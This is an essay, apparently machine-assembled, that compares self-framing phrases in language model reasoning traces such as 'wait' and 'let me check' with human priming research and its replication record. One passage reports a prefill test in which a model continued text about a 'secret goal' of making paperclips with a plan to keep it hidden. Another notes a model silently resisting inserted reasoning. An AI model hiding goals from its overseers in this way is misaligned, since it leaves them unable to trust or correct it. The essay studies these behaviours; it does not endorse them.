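# Self-Framing Phrases in Language Model Output and the Comparison with Human Priming

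## What the question asks and which answers are possible

Self-framing phrases are words that a language model writes about its own stance, confidence or way of working, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" or "I will go through this carefully". They are most visible in the output of reasoning models, which developers train to write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the answer. A model that writes "let me check" often checks something next, but this doesn't show whether the phrase caused the check or only accompanied it.

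The pattern can be compared with priming in people. In psychology, priming is the effect of an earlier stimulus on a later response when nobody asked the person to let the stimulus influence the response. For example, someone who has just read "doctor" recognises "nurse" a little faster. The bolder claim that incidental words or images change overt behaviour, such as walking speed, is called behavioural priming and has a poor replication record. The comparison therefore depends largely on which kind of priming is meant.

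*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models react to factual errors in what users write, notes that "wait" in human speech marks reflection and correction as well as a literal pause. The study found the word in over 95% of traces from Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 17.6% for Mistral Small 4 and 2.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models received the same kind of input, so most of the difference probably comes from training.

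Such words are easy to count, but the count is much harder to interpret. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a word list that its researchers fixed before running any intervention. The list covers reversals ("hold on", "scratch that", "on second thought") and revisions ("let me redo", "going back"). "Wait" alone made up 87% of the reversal matches. The researchers call the count a surface measure because they had not compared it with hand labels. *ReflCtrl* (2025) treats "Wait" and "Let me check" as markers that a model has switched from producing new reasoning to evaluating earlier reasoning, and uses a second model to validate the labels. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of mind only where a trace contains both a cue and a material revision of the plan, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis.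 This stricter standard is safer here, because treating the phrase alone as proof of reconsidering assumes the answer.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Once "all" is added, the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. A word the model has written changes the probabilities for the next word, just as a word from the user would.

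In a weak sense, then, every word a model writes can influence the rest. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out that a story in which Billy wakes up in a hotel will go differently from one in which he wakes up in a spaceship. They looked for such forks in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by replacing single tokens with other likely ones and generating the rest many times. Some forks were unsurprising. If the model wrote that the current year was 2021, it went on to name Queen Elizabeth as head of state, and if it wrote 2024, it named King Charles. Other forks occurred at a choice between "that" and "who", or at a punctuation mark. Still, Bigelow and colleagues expected most substitutions of one likely token for another to make only superficial changes to the text. One has to measure whether "wait" tends to occur at a fork.

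### The methods and their names

Prefilling means placing text in the model's own turn and letting the model continue from it. *Pushback in a Haystack* prefilled the output with "Wait a minute" for 500 information-seeking inputs per model and language.

Resampling means generating text many times from a fixed point to see how later outcomes vary. For example, a researcher can cut a reasoning trace just before the words "let me check", have the model continue it a hundred times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that causal claims about reasoning need something like resampling, because any one trace is only one of many that the same prompt could have produced.

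They also distinguish on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written itself at that point, from off-policy text, which comes from outside. Suppose a model has just reached two different totals for the same sum in its trace. If it continues with "hm, those don't match, let me redo the second" in one of fifty tries, that sentence is on-policy, and a researcher can keep it and discard the other forty-nine continuations. If the researcher instead types in "I shall now proceed with the utmost care", that sentence is off-policy for most models.

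The distinction matters because a model may not continue from foreign text as it would from its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested trivial preferences, such as independent over blockbuster video games, by inserting text that argued for the option the model normally rejects. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, whether the text was its own, it identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions as foreign, depending on where they were placed. It never identified its own text as foreign. When the insertion was in the reasoning, the model moved away from the inserted position in nearly half of cases, often without mentioning the insertion. A prefilled phrase may therefore seem to have no effect because the model treated it as foreign.

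Activation steering can change the internal state behind a phrase without adding the phrase to the text. It adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while the model runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions to bring out reasoning behaviours in base models, which have learned to predict text and had no further training. For instance, adding a direction for backtracking should make a base model return to an earlier step even when the text contains no "wait".

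### Four possible answers

The phrase may change what follows through its meaning, if only in the sense that different words of the same length would have had a different effect. In the human text from which a model learned, people who wrote "let me check" mostly went on to check, so a good predictor of text will continue in the same way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who has to work out what sort of character is speaking, and a character's words about itself are rich evidence. The paper describes a test in which the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 was prefilled with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan for keeping quiet about it. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training ever encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in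 writing about AI takeover.

A second possibility is that the phrase only adds text, and with it computation, since the network runs once more for every token. Meaningless tokens can help a model. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to about 72% on sums that required one recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. The three kinds of filler helped about equally, scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question did not help. The researchers could also read intermediate results of the calculation from the model's activations at the dots. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage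 points on multiple-choice questions from filler such as spaces and full stops, though long runs of a padding token severely hurt most of the models.

These results make the idea credible, but they do not carry over directly to a short phrase. The gains on recalled facts came with 50 to 500 filler items, and "let me check" is three words long. If a self-framing phrase helps through computation, most of the help has to come from the longer working that follows it. The meaning of the phrase is an obvious candidate for why that working is longer. Finding longer traces and better answers after "wait" therefore does not establish whether computation or meaning explains the improvement.

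The phrase may also be a sign of a course that the earlier text has already set. For example, a slip in the text may make both the word "wait" and the correction likely. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) traces what happens inside a model before it writes "Wait". Signals that the researchers interpret as monitoring appear first, followed by signals related to the organisation of the discourse, and the word itself becomes likely only in the last layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines 146 episodes in which a model strayed from the topic and then corrected itself. Activity in a set of internal features was 4.4 times higher during the stray passage than in comparable text without a correction, and it began to change before any words of correction appeared. The researchers warn that this order does not establish that the features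 caused the correction. They also found that the visible off-topic text was enough to set off the restart, so explaining it does not require a hidden state beyond what the text supplies.

Lastly, the phrase may be a habit of style that has no effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In most traces, a single sentence took the model from no settled answer to its final one. Google's Gemma 4 26B typically reached that point after 13–23% of the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models often hedged and rechecked after that point, but the answer didn't change. They also corrupted a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the corrupted numbers came after the decisive sentence, and in 61% when they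 came before it.

That is good evidence that many late phrases do not affect the answer, but it has two limitations. The researchers kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence. They also identified the decisive sentence in hindsight, so if a late "wait" had overturned the answer, they would have counted the earlier answer as a passing guess. The phrases after the boundary were therefore to some extent selected because they did not change the answer.

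The four answers predict different things.

| What the phrase does | Swap it for filler of equal length | Delete it and resample | Compare ordinary traces with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts through its meaning | The effect goes | Later text changes | They differ |
| Buys computation | The effect stays | Later text changes | They differ |
| Signals a course already set | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | They differ |
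| Decorates | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | No systematic difference |

Ordinary traces are the easiest evidence to collect, but decoration is the only answer they can rule out. One answer also need not fit every occurrence of a phrase. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the jump in the answer's probability. Those before the jump tend to open an alternative or extend the line of thought ("Wait, but in this case"), while those after it tend to introduce a double-check of a result the model already has. The same word could therefore be a fork before the jump and decoration after it.

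### Why the causal question is cleaner for a model than for a person

Nobody can return a person to the moment before they said "let me check" and have them say something else. Observers also cannot fully see the person's mood, tiredness or intention. Psychologists therefore assign people at random to different conditions and compare the groups, which requires many people and gives an average effect.

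A language model can go back to exactly the same point. Just before the phrase, its state depends only on its fixed weights and on the text so far. What comes next depends on a random draw. Two continuations from the same point therefore differ only by chance, and if one of them begins with "let me check", chance put the phrase there. In effect the sampling procedure runs a randomised trial at every token. Write h for the earlier text, w for the phrase, w′ for some alternative and Y for a later event, such as catching an error. The effect of the phrase at that point is

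P(Y | h, w) − P(Y | h, w′),

and one estimates it by generating many continuations of each kind. A single pair would not do, since those two could differ by luck.

Comparing different traces loses this advantage because the earlier text also varies, and it confounds the comparison by influencing both the phrase and the outcome. Hard problems, for example, produce more muddled reasoning, more uses of "wait" and more wrong answers, so "wait" can correlate with wrong answers even if every use of it helps.

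Even with a fixed starting point, the difference reflects the whole phrase, its length and punctuation as well as its meaning. It also depends on the alternative. Comparing "let me check" with no phrase is a different experiment from comparing it with "so the answer is". The result applies only to that starting point, and the phrase may have no effect at another.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all texts have careful authors, who check their work 80% of the time, and half have hasty authors, who check 30% of the time. Careful authors write "let me check" 60% of the time, and hasty authors 10% of the time. A language model has learned these regularities perfectly, and nothing in the text so far shows which kind of author wrote it.

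Before the phrase, the chance of checking is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Bayes' rule shows what the phrase adds:

P(careful | phrase) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

P(check | phrase) ≈ 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.3 ≈ 0.73

If the phrase does not appear, the chance of a careful author falls to 0.31 and the chance of checking to 0.45.

When the model writes freely, the phrase appears in 35% of texts, and the overall rate of checking is 0.35 × 0.73 + 0.65 × 0.45, which is 0.55 again, because the gain in texts with the phrase offsets the loss in texts without it. If an experimenter forces the phrase into every text, the model checks 73% of the time, a gain of 18 points. Both results are correct, even though the model and the phrase are the same.

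Making the human authors write "let me check" would leave their rate of checking at 0.55, because a hasty person who writes the phrase is still hasty. For them, the phrase was only a sign of how careful they were. The model has no author behind it and only the text to go by, so the phrase itself makes checking more likely.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out the general form of this effect and regarded it as an error. In their simplest case, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and a model learns from an expert who knows which box has the prize. The model lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own pick as evidence of what the expert knew and predicts the prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. They call this a self-delusion. To correct it, they treat the model's own output as an intervention,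 which carries no information about the hidden author. A model corrected in this way would check 55% of the time, with or without the forced phrase.

They add that the problem shrinks when the rest of the text is informative about the author. Suppose the earlier text always reveals whether the author is careful or hasty. Forcing the phrase would then leave careful texts at 80% and hasty ones at 30%. Yet someone who pooled ordinary traces and compared those with the phrase to those without it would still find 73% against 45%, the same figures as when the phrase was a cause. Collecting more traces, however many, would not distinguish the two cases, but a single experiment with a fixed starting point would.

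Real models differ from the example because most have been trained to do more than predict human text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) defines the size of such a delusion as the divergence between the model's choices and those of a policy that sees the hidden state, and notes that a small amount of further training on the right distribution removes it. Some evidence also suggests that trained models process their own text differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words. In models with further training, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on text from elsewhere, while a base model showed no such gap between its own text and that of other models. The gap was close to zero in models of about two billion parameters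 and largest at about seventy billion. A phrase from outside may therefore affect a model differently from the same phrase in its own sampled text, which is another reason to check where the words came from in any experiment.

### Five tests of likeness to priming

An effect of the phrase on what follows would not yet make it priming. Five conditions together would make the likeness a close one.

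1. The effect is causal. Priming is by definition something a stimulus does, so a phrase that only signals a course already set fails at once.

2. It works by association and not as an instruction. If someone tells you to check your sums and you check them, nobody calls that priming. This is a demanding condition for self-framing phrases, because "let me check" states a plan, and a model that then checks may simply be carrying the plan out. Looser words such as "hmm" are better candidates.

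3. The cue can be incidental to the task. A "wait" in the middle of a proof is about the proof. A fairer analogue would be the word "carefully" in a sentence about pouring tea, followed by an unrelated sum on which the model then made fewer slips.

4. The effect fades with distance. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested this for the simplest kind of priming, the repetition of a word, in people and in 15 models. People who sorted words into living and nonliving things took 648 milliseconds at first sight of a word and 539 at the fourth, and the benefit shrank as more words came in between. In most of the models that had been through instruction training it shrank too, and in the largest Qwen model of that kind repetition ended up doing harm. Base models gained as much after fifteen intervening words as after one. Fading is therefore not something one can take for granted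 in a model, and an effect that persists at full strength across a long trace would look more like a standing change of context than like priming in people.

5. It replicates. Behavioural priming ran into trouble on exactly this point. An exact repetition is cheap with a model, so the harder requirement is that the effect survives a change of wording, of task and of model family.

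## Human priming research and its replication record

Human priming effects have replicated very unevenly. Two kinds have held up well: people recognise a word faster after a related word, and they tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. Behavioural priming has a much weaker replication record.

### Semantic and structural priming

In semantic priming, people recognize a word faster after seeing another with a related meaning. The classic test is the lexical decision task, which Meyer and Schvaneveldt introduced in 1971. Participants see a string of letters and press one key if it is a word and another if it is not. *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming* (Sherman and Rivers, 2021) describes how people confirm that "doctor" is a word sooner after "nurse" than after "paper". Each participant usually completes hundreds of trials with both related and unrelated pairs,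 so researchers can compare the same person's response times for the two kinds.

Semantic priming is a small and very regular effect. The Semantic Priming Project, which covered 1,661 English words, found that people responded 23 to 25 milliseconds faster after a related word than after an unrelated one. Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, extended the test to 19 languages and analysed data from 25,163 participants. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected any data. They chose related pairs by computing how similar the contexts of two words are in film subtitles, and made unrelated pairs by shuffling. Each person judged whether each of about 800 strings was a word, and half were not. Fewer than one pair in five was related, so trying to guess the next word would seldom have helped.

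People responded 31 milliseconds faster after a related word (95% confidence interval 29.8 to 31.5). The effect was 0.12 times the spread in a person's own response times overall and between 0.09 and 0.15 times in every language, with English near the bottom of that range.

The average priming effect is much more dependable than any one person's score. When Buchanan and colleagues compared two halves of each participant's trials, the reliability of the priming score was only 0.08, where 1 would be perfect. For individual words, it was 0.56. A finding can therefore replicate in 19 languages and still be nearly useless for predicting who will show it. The project did not try to separate automatic from deliberate processes.

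Structural priming is the tendency of speakers to reuse the form of a recent sentence. In the design that Kathryn Bock introduced in 1986, a speaker repeats a sentence and then describes an unrelated picture. Someone who has just repeated "the pilot gave a map to the guide" is more likely to say "the girl is handing a brush to the boy" than "the girl is handing the boy a brush". *A Meta-Analysis of Syntactic Priming in Language Production* (Mahowald, James and colleagues, 2016) pooled 73 articles and estimated that speakers who would otherwise choose a form half the time choose it about 63% of the time after a sentence of the same form, and 77% of the time if the two sentences also share a word such as the verb. The articles were all published in journals, which tend to favor positive results, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

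Both effects are limited to language. They change how quickly a person recognises a word or which of two equally good sentences the person uses, but they don't make anyone more careful.

### Words about old age and walking speed

In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows tried to show that words could also change behavior. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the first of the 1996 experiments, in which 34 students at New York University unscrambled sentences such as "they her bother see usually". Some students got sentences with rude words, and others got sentences with polite or neutral ones. The students then went to find the experimenter, who was busy talking to someone. Those who had been given rude words were more likely to interrupt.

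In the experiment that became famous, students unscrambled sentences, which for some of them included words about old age. A researcher then timed them as they walked down a corridor, supposedly on the way to another study. Students who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly. In another experiment, participants saw faces of Black men too briefly to notice them and then reacted more aggressively when a supposed computer error forced them to start again.

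Bargh and his colleagues ran the walking experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and found large effects of d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. The effect size d is the difference between two group means divided by the groups' standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With 15 people in each group, d has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so an experiment of this size cannot establish a modest effect.

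Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment in Belgium with more participants and replaced the stopwatch with infrared sensors. The old-age words did not slow anyone down. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect that participants who had met the old-age words would walk more slowly, and others to expect that they would walk faster. The words did slow people down, but only when the experimenter expected slower walking. Times that experimenters took by hand matched their expectations even more closely than the objective times did.

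This shows that an experimenter's expectation can produce the effect, though not that it did so in 1996. Bargh replied that in the original study neither the experimenter nor the person with the stopwatch knew which words a student had seen. If so, expectation is a poor explanation of the original result, but the replication with infrared timing still failed. Bargh also objected that the Belgian instructions had drawn attention to walking, that old-age words in all 30 sentences were too obvious, and that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness.

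Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and persistent critic of priming research, examines these objections in *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on his blog, Replication Index. He notes that Doyen and colleagues asked 80 people which ideas they associated with old age and picked the common answers, whereas the original team never checked such associations. Doyen's group later ran another version to address Bargh's concerns, and it also failed to replicate the effect.

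Gilder and Heerey (2018) revisited the role of experimenters' beliefs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results*, they do not think their results invalidate earlier priming research, but they advise some scepticism towards studies that neither blind the experimenter to the conditions nor measure the effect of the experimenter's beliefs.

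The 2012 failure to replicate was less of a break with earlier results than it seemed. Two experiments by Dijksterhuis and colleagues in 1998 had included the same comparison and found d = 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. Few readers took this as a failed replication because the paper focused on a reversal of the effect when people first thought about a particular old person (the Dutch Queen Mother). Later studies found effects from d = −0.05 to above 1.

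Replication Index pools 15 tests from 12 studies and, after correcting for selective publication, estimates an effect of d = 0.42, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.10 to 1.03, which is consistent with both Bargh's results and Doyen's. If the true effect were 0.42, an experiment with 30 people would reach significance about one time in five, and two such experiments would both reach it about one time in 25. Bargh and his colleagues were therefore lucky, or something in their procedure inflated the difference. Sherman and Rivers, who are much more sympathetic to priming research, also conclude that the effect must be at best substantially smaller than originally reported and that its status is still not entirely clear.

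### Professors and hostile sentences

In 1998 Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that participants who had first thought about a typical professor scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia test than those who had thought about football hooligans. O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication in 40 laboratories. In the 23 laboratories that met all the criteria, with 4,493 participants in total, the difference was 0.14 percentage points.

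Another replication revisited a 1979 study by Srull and Wyer on which much of this work had built. Srull and Wyer asked students to unscramble sentences that were mostly hostile for some students and mostly neutral for others. The students then read about a man called Donald, whose behaviour was ambiguous, and rated his personality. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. The 1979 study had only four participants in each combination of conditions, and its published statistics may contain an error.

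In *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) repeated the central comparison in 26 laboratories. They consulted Wyer and registered the procedure in advance. They changed the man's name from Donald to Ronald because "Donald" might have made participants think of Donald Trump. The main analysis covered 22 laboratories and 5,610 people. Participants who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.16.

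That interval just excludes zero, but the difference on a second measure was in the opposite direction. Participants also rated the hostility of ambiguous acts, such as demanding one's money back from a sales clerk. Those given the hostile sentences rated the acts 0.08 points less hostile, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.01. With all 26 laboratories included, this difference grew to −0.10 and its interval excluded zero. If the first result is a small success for priming, the second is a failure of about the same size.

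An earlier meta-analysis of priming and impressions of people found d = 0.35, whereas the 0.08 figure is in points on the rating scale. The intervals for individual laboratories imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 points, so 0.08 points corresponds to a d of about 0.06, or a sixth of the earlier estimate.

Participants in the replication worked through a packet of tasks in a classroom, whereas Srull and Wyer had sent theirs to a second researcher who was supposedly running a different study. Wyer thought this difference might be important. The replication measured participants' judgement of a stranger, not their behaviour. Opinions of a stranger should be easier to change than behaviour, which makes the result more of a problem for behavioural priming.

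### Meta-analyses and close replications

The two largest meta-analyses of behavioural priming, which average the results of many studies, both found a positive effect. Weingarten and colleagues pooled 133 studies in which participants were exposed to words linked to an action or goal, such as "go" or "achieve", before researchers measured their behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.35. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covered 351 studies and included primes that do not name an action, such as money, God or a national flag. The average effect was d = 0.37, and it was about the same for both kinds of prime.

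In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) reviewed only close replications, which follow the original procedure as exactly as possible. They found 70, covering 49 original findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, ten times as many as the original studies. The average effect size was 0.72 in the original studies and 0.14 in the replications.

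Whether a replication succeeded depended almost entirely on who ran it. Of the 18 replications with at least one of the original authors on the team, 12 succeeded, with an average d of 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded. Their average d was 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03, and their results varied no more than chance would produce. A real effect that appeared only in some circumstances should have produced more variation.

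We cannot attribute the whole difference to authorship, because the successful replications also tended to be smaller, and only one of the 12 was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had publicly fixed their analysis beforehand. Of the 27 preregistered replications, 26 failed. Original authors may know how to run the procedure properly, or they may have had more freedom in how they analysed and reported the results. The first explanation is harder to accept because more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications and none of them succeeded.

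### How selective publication inflates an average

The averages of 0.37 in the literature and 0.002 in independent replications can both be calculated correctly. Suppose a prime has no effect, and researchers run 200 experiments on it with 20 people in each of two groups. The two groups will still differ by chance in every experiment, but the difference has to reach d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. About five experiments will reach that threshold in the predicted direction, and they will average about 0.77. The other 195 will average about −0.02.

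Now suppose that journals print all five successes and only five of the others. A meta-analysis of the ten published papers gives

(5 × 0.77 + 5 × (−0.02)) / 10 ≈ 0.38.

The true effect is zero, and nobody has fabricated any data. Pooling more papers of this kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

The example also shows a difficulty for critics who attribute the average effect to selective publication alone. It takes 200 experiments to yield ten papers. At that rate, the 351 studies in the meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues would imply about 7,000 experiments, most of them unpublished, which is hard to believe. But researchers can also produce more false successes by trying several outcomes, excluding participants whose data don't fit, or stopping when the result looks good. If such choices turned a fifth of null experiments into successes, 200 experiments would yield 40 successes.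 If 40 of the unsuccessful experiments were also published, 351 published studies would require fewer than 900 experiments. A small real effect in some of the studies would reduce the number further. Selective publication probably did not create the whole average on its own, since these research choices and small real effects could also have contributed.

Meta-analysts try to correct for publication bias. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so one method checks whether they report larger effects than big studies and, if they do, extrapolates to what a study of unlimited size would find. Replication Index's *Priming*, another of Schimmack's posts, reports that such a correction lowered Dai and colleagues' average effect from 0.37 to 0.29. A related correction was compatible with a value as low as 0.025, according to Replication Index's *Priming MAY Work*. Each correction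 relies on an assumption about which studies are missing, and nobody can check that assumption directly.

Estimating priming effects from preregistered studies involves much less guesswork, and several sources find little or no effect in them. Replication Index gives an average of 0.02 for the preregistered studies in the meta-analysis, though only three of the 224 reports included such studies. Mac Giolla and colleagues also found 0.02 for preregistered replications, with a wide interval from −0.13 to 0.17. An earlier meta-analysis of money priming, summarised by Dai and colleagues, found significant effects in published and unpublished reports but not in preregistered ones. The difference between unpublished and preregistered reports suggests that journals are not the only source of bias.

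Schimmack's pooling of studies on old-age words is a new analysis, but *Priming MAY Work* adds little evidence because it consists largely of an assessment that he asked ChatGPT to write. The most useful criticism in Replication Index's list concerns participants' awareness of the primes. About 84% of the effects in the meta-analysis came from primes that participants could see, and only 38% came from studies that questioned participants step by step afterwards about what they had noticed. Some of the average effect may therefore come from people who noticed a hint and knowingly followed it, which would be a real influence on behaviour but not the unconscious one that made priming remarkable.

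### What defenders reply

Defenders argue that priming depends heavily on context, so a replication may have failed because the researchers unknowingly changed something that mattered. This is a reasonable explanation for a single failure, but all 52 independent replications failed, compared with only six of the 18 that involved an original author. Context could explain these 52 failures only if an unknown obstacle affected every independent replication. Mac Giolla and colleagues ask proponents to specify in advance when an effect should appear, since otherwise no failure could count against it. They concede that the independent teams tested only 35 findings and may have picked ones they already doubted.

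Albarracín and Dai (2021) make a more specific complaint in *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*. In an earlier study, Albarracín had primed ideas of action and inaction after using a lexical decision task to check that the words brought those ideas to mind in students in Florida. Thirteen years later, a replication project used a different check, which did not show that the words had activated the intended ideas. If a prime never brings an idea to mind, its failure to change behaviour is little evidence of whether the idea would have done so. Researchers can test this explanation, which makes it better than an appeal to unknown obstacles, but it would have to hold for a large share of the failures.

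They also point out that a prime's meaning depends on its context. Participants who had been playing a mixed-motive game became more cooperative after the words "act nice" and less cooperative after "nice act". Their explanation is that the first sounds like a suggestion and the second like praise for something already done. Participants may also recognise priming by now, since psychology textbooks have described it for two decades, and people who notice an attempt to influence them often resist it.

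Albarracin and Dai compare the average effect size of 0.35 with accepted findings elsewhere in psychology, such as the average effects of behavioural interventions (0.21) and of a pending intention's disruption of memory (0.51). The comparison makes 0.35 look believable, but it doesn't address whether selective publication produced the figure. Their better evidence is that the meta-analysis by Weingarten and colleagues included an unusually high share of unpublished work and that the average survived every correction they tried.

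#### Whether "social priming" is one thing

Critics often call the disputed effects "social priming". Sherman and Rivers argue that the label has no coherent meaning. They point out that nothing about old age and walking speed is particularly social, while many reliable priming tasks use social material, such as faces of different races, and nobody calls those tasks social priming. They consider "behavioural priming" little better, because pressing a key is also behaviour. They trace the popularity of the term "social priming" to a 2012 open letter in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned priming researchers of a "train wreck".

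Some researchers argue that the disputed studies share a design. Almost all of them put different people in each condition and measure each person once. The dependable studies put the same people through every condition, usually over hundreds of trials. All 29 priming effects that Kahneman described in a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* came from studies with the weaker design.

Data from four dependable tasks show how much the choice of design matters. All four effects were clear in the full data, but when the analysis kept only one trial from each person, as in the weaker design, only one effect remained significant, and only just. The results were then used to calculate how many participants each design would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

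| Task | Same people in every condition | Different people in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a string is a word, after a related or unrelated word | 17 | 602 |
| Naming the ink colour of a colour word | 21 | 404 |
| Telling guns from tools, after a Black or a white face | 67 | 102 |
| Judging how threatening a blurred face is, after a Black or a white face | 74 | 792 |

If detecting semantic priming takes 602 people in the weaker design, 30 people were too few to settle anything about walking speed. Part of the difference between the designs comes from the number of answers each person gives, but the original studies had both the weaker design and few answers per person. An experiment that restarts a language model from the same point many times gets the more efficient design with almost no extra effort.

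This explains why the original studies were unreliable, but it does not show that their conclusions were correct, and Sherman and Rivers do not claim that it does. They cite nine experiments with 1,325 participants that found no evidence that thoughts of romance change how people spend money. The independent replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues reviewed had enough participants between them to place the average effect within 0.03 of zero, so a lack of participants cannot explain that result. However, the review excluded studies that put the same people through every condition, so its conclusion does not apply to the tasks in the table. In a reply to their commentators, Sherman and Rivers maintain that priming studies of that kind with social content are robust.

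### Proposed mechanisms

The standard explanation for semantic priming is spreading activation, which treats memory as a network with stronger connections between related ideas. Reading "nurse" activates that idea, and some of the activation passes to "doctor", so the reader needs less evidence from the page to recognise the word. This explains faster recognition, but explaining why a prime would make someone walk more slowly requires a further step.

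Bargh and others proposed the perception–behaviour link to explain how an activated idea could affect action. In 1890 William James had proposed that picturing an action tends to set it off. The modern version does not require the person to be conscious of the picture. On this account, words about old age activate the idea of old age, which activates the idea of slowness, which makes the person walk more slowly. The poor replication record of the walking experiments is evidence against this last step but not against the earlier ones, which semantic priming experiments test separately.

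An alternative explanation is goal activation, in which a word such as "win" may activate something the person already wants, and the person then pursues it. Unlike mere association, this account predicts that the effect will be stronger when the person values the goal, and that it will last, or even grow, until the person has had a chance to satisfy it. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects for goals that people valued more, and some evidence that the effects persist. They also cite studies in which drink-related primes affected only thirsty people, and one in which words about thrift or prestige influenced choices more after eight minutes than after three. Dai and colleagues found that lowering the value of a behaviour weakened the effect only when the prime named a behaviour.

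The theory predicts these patterns, but they come from the same literature whose average effect is in doubt, and from only a small part of it. According to Replication Index, 89% of the studies in the larger meta-analysis did not manipulate the value of the goal, and 82% had no intervening task between the prime and the behaviour.

The distinction between priming an association and priming a goal is still useful for self-framing phrases. "Let me check" names an action, so among the human primes it is closer to words such as "achieve" than to words such as "money". If the phrase works by association alone, its influence should fade over the following sentences, but if it works like a goal, its influence should last until the model has checked something and then drop. A researcher can look for either pattern in a model's text whether or not the human findings replicate.

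Experimenter expectation explains the human results without any effect of the prime. An experimenter who expects slow walking may speak or move differently, or press the stopwatch late. A language model cannot pick up a tone of voice, and software can do the timing. But a researcher who expects "wait" to help can still try ten wordings and report only the one that worked. The average of such reports would be too high for the same reason as in the example of the 200 experiments.

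## How people's own words about themselves affect what they do

In the priming experiments, a researcher chose the words, and participants mostly did not know their purpose. A model writes its own self-framing phrases and then continues from them, so a closer human comparison is with people's words about themselves, such as the plans they make or the things they mutter before a speech. Some effects of such words have held up better than behavioural priming, though they are smaller than early studies suggested. In these studies too, the researcher usually supplies the wording.

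### If-then plans

"I want to eat more fruit" states a goal, while "If I want a snack, then I will eat an apple first" is a plan that ties an action to an occasion. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called such plans implementation intentions. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) traces the idea to an old dispute between Narziss Ach and Kurt Lewin. Ach thought an intention was merely an associative link between a future situation and a response, while Lewin thought it was more like a need. In 1993, Gollwitzer proposed that people form both goals and plans, and that a plan helps by creating the kind of link Ach had described.

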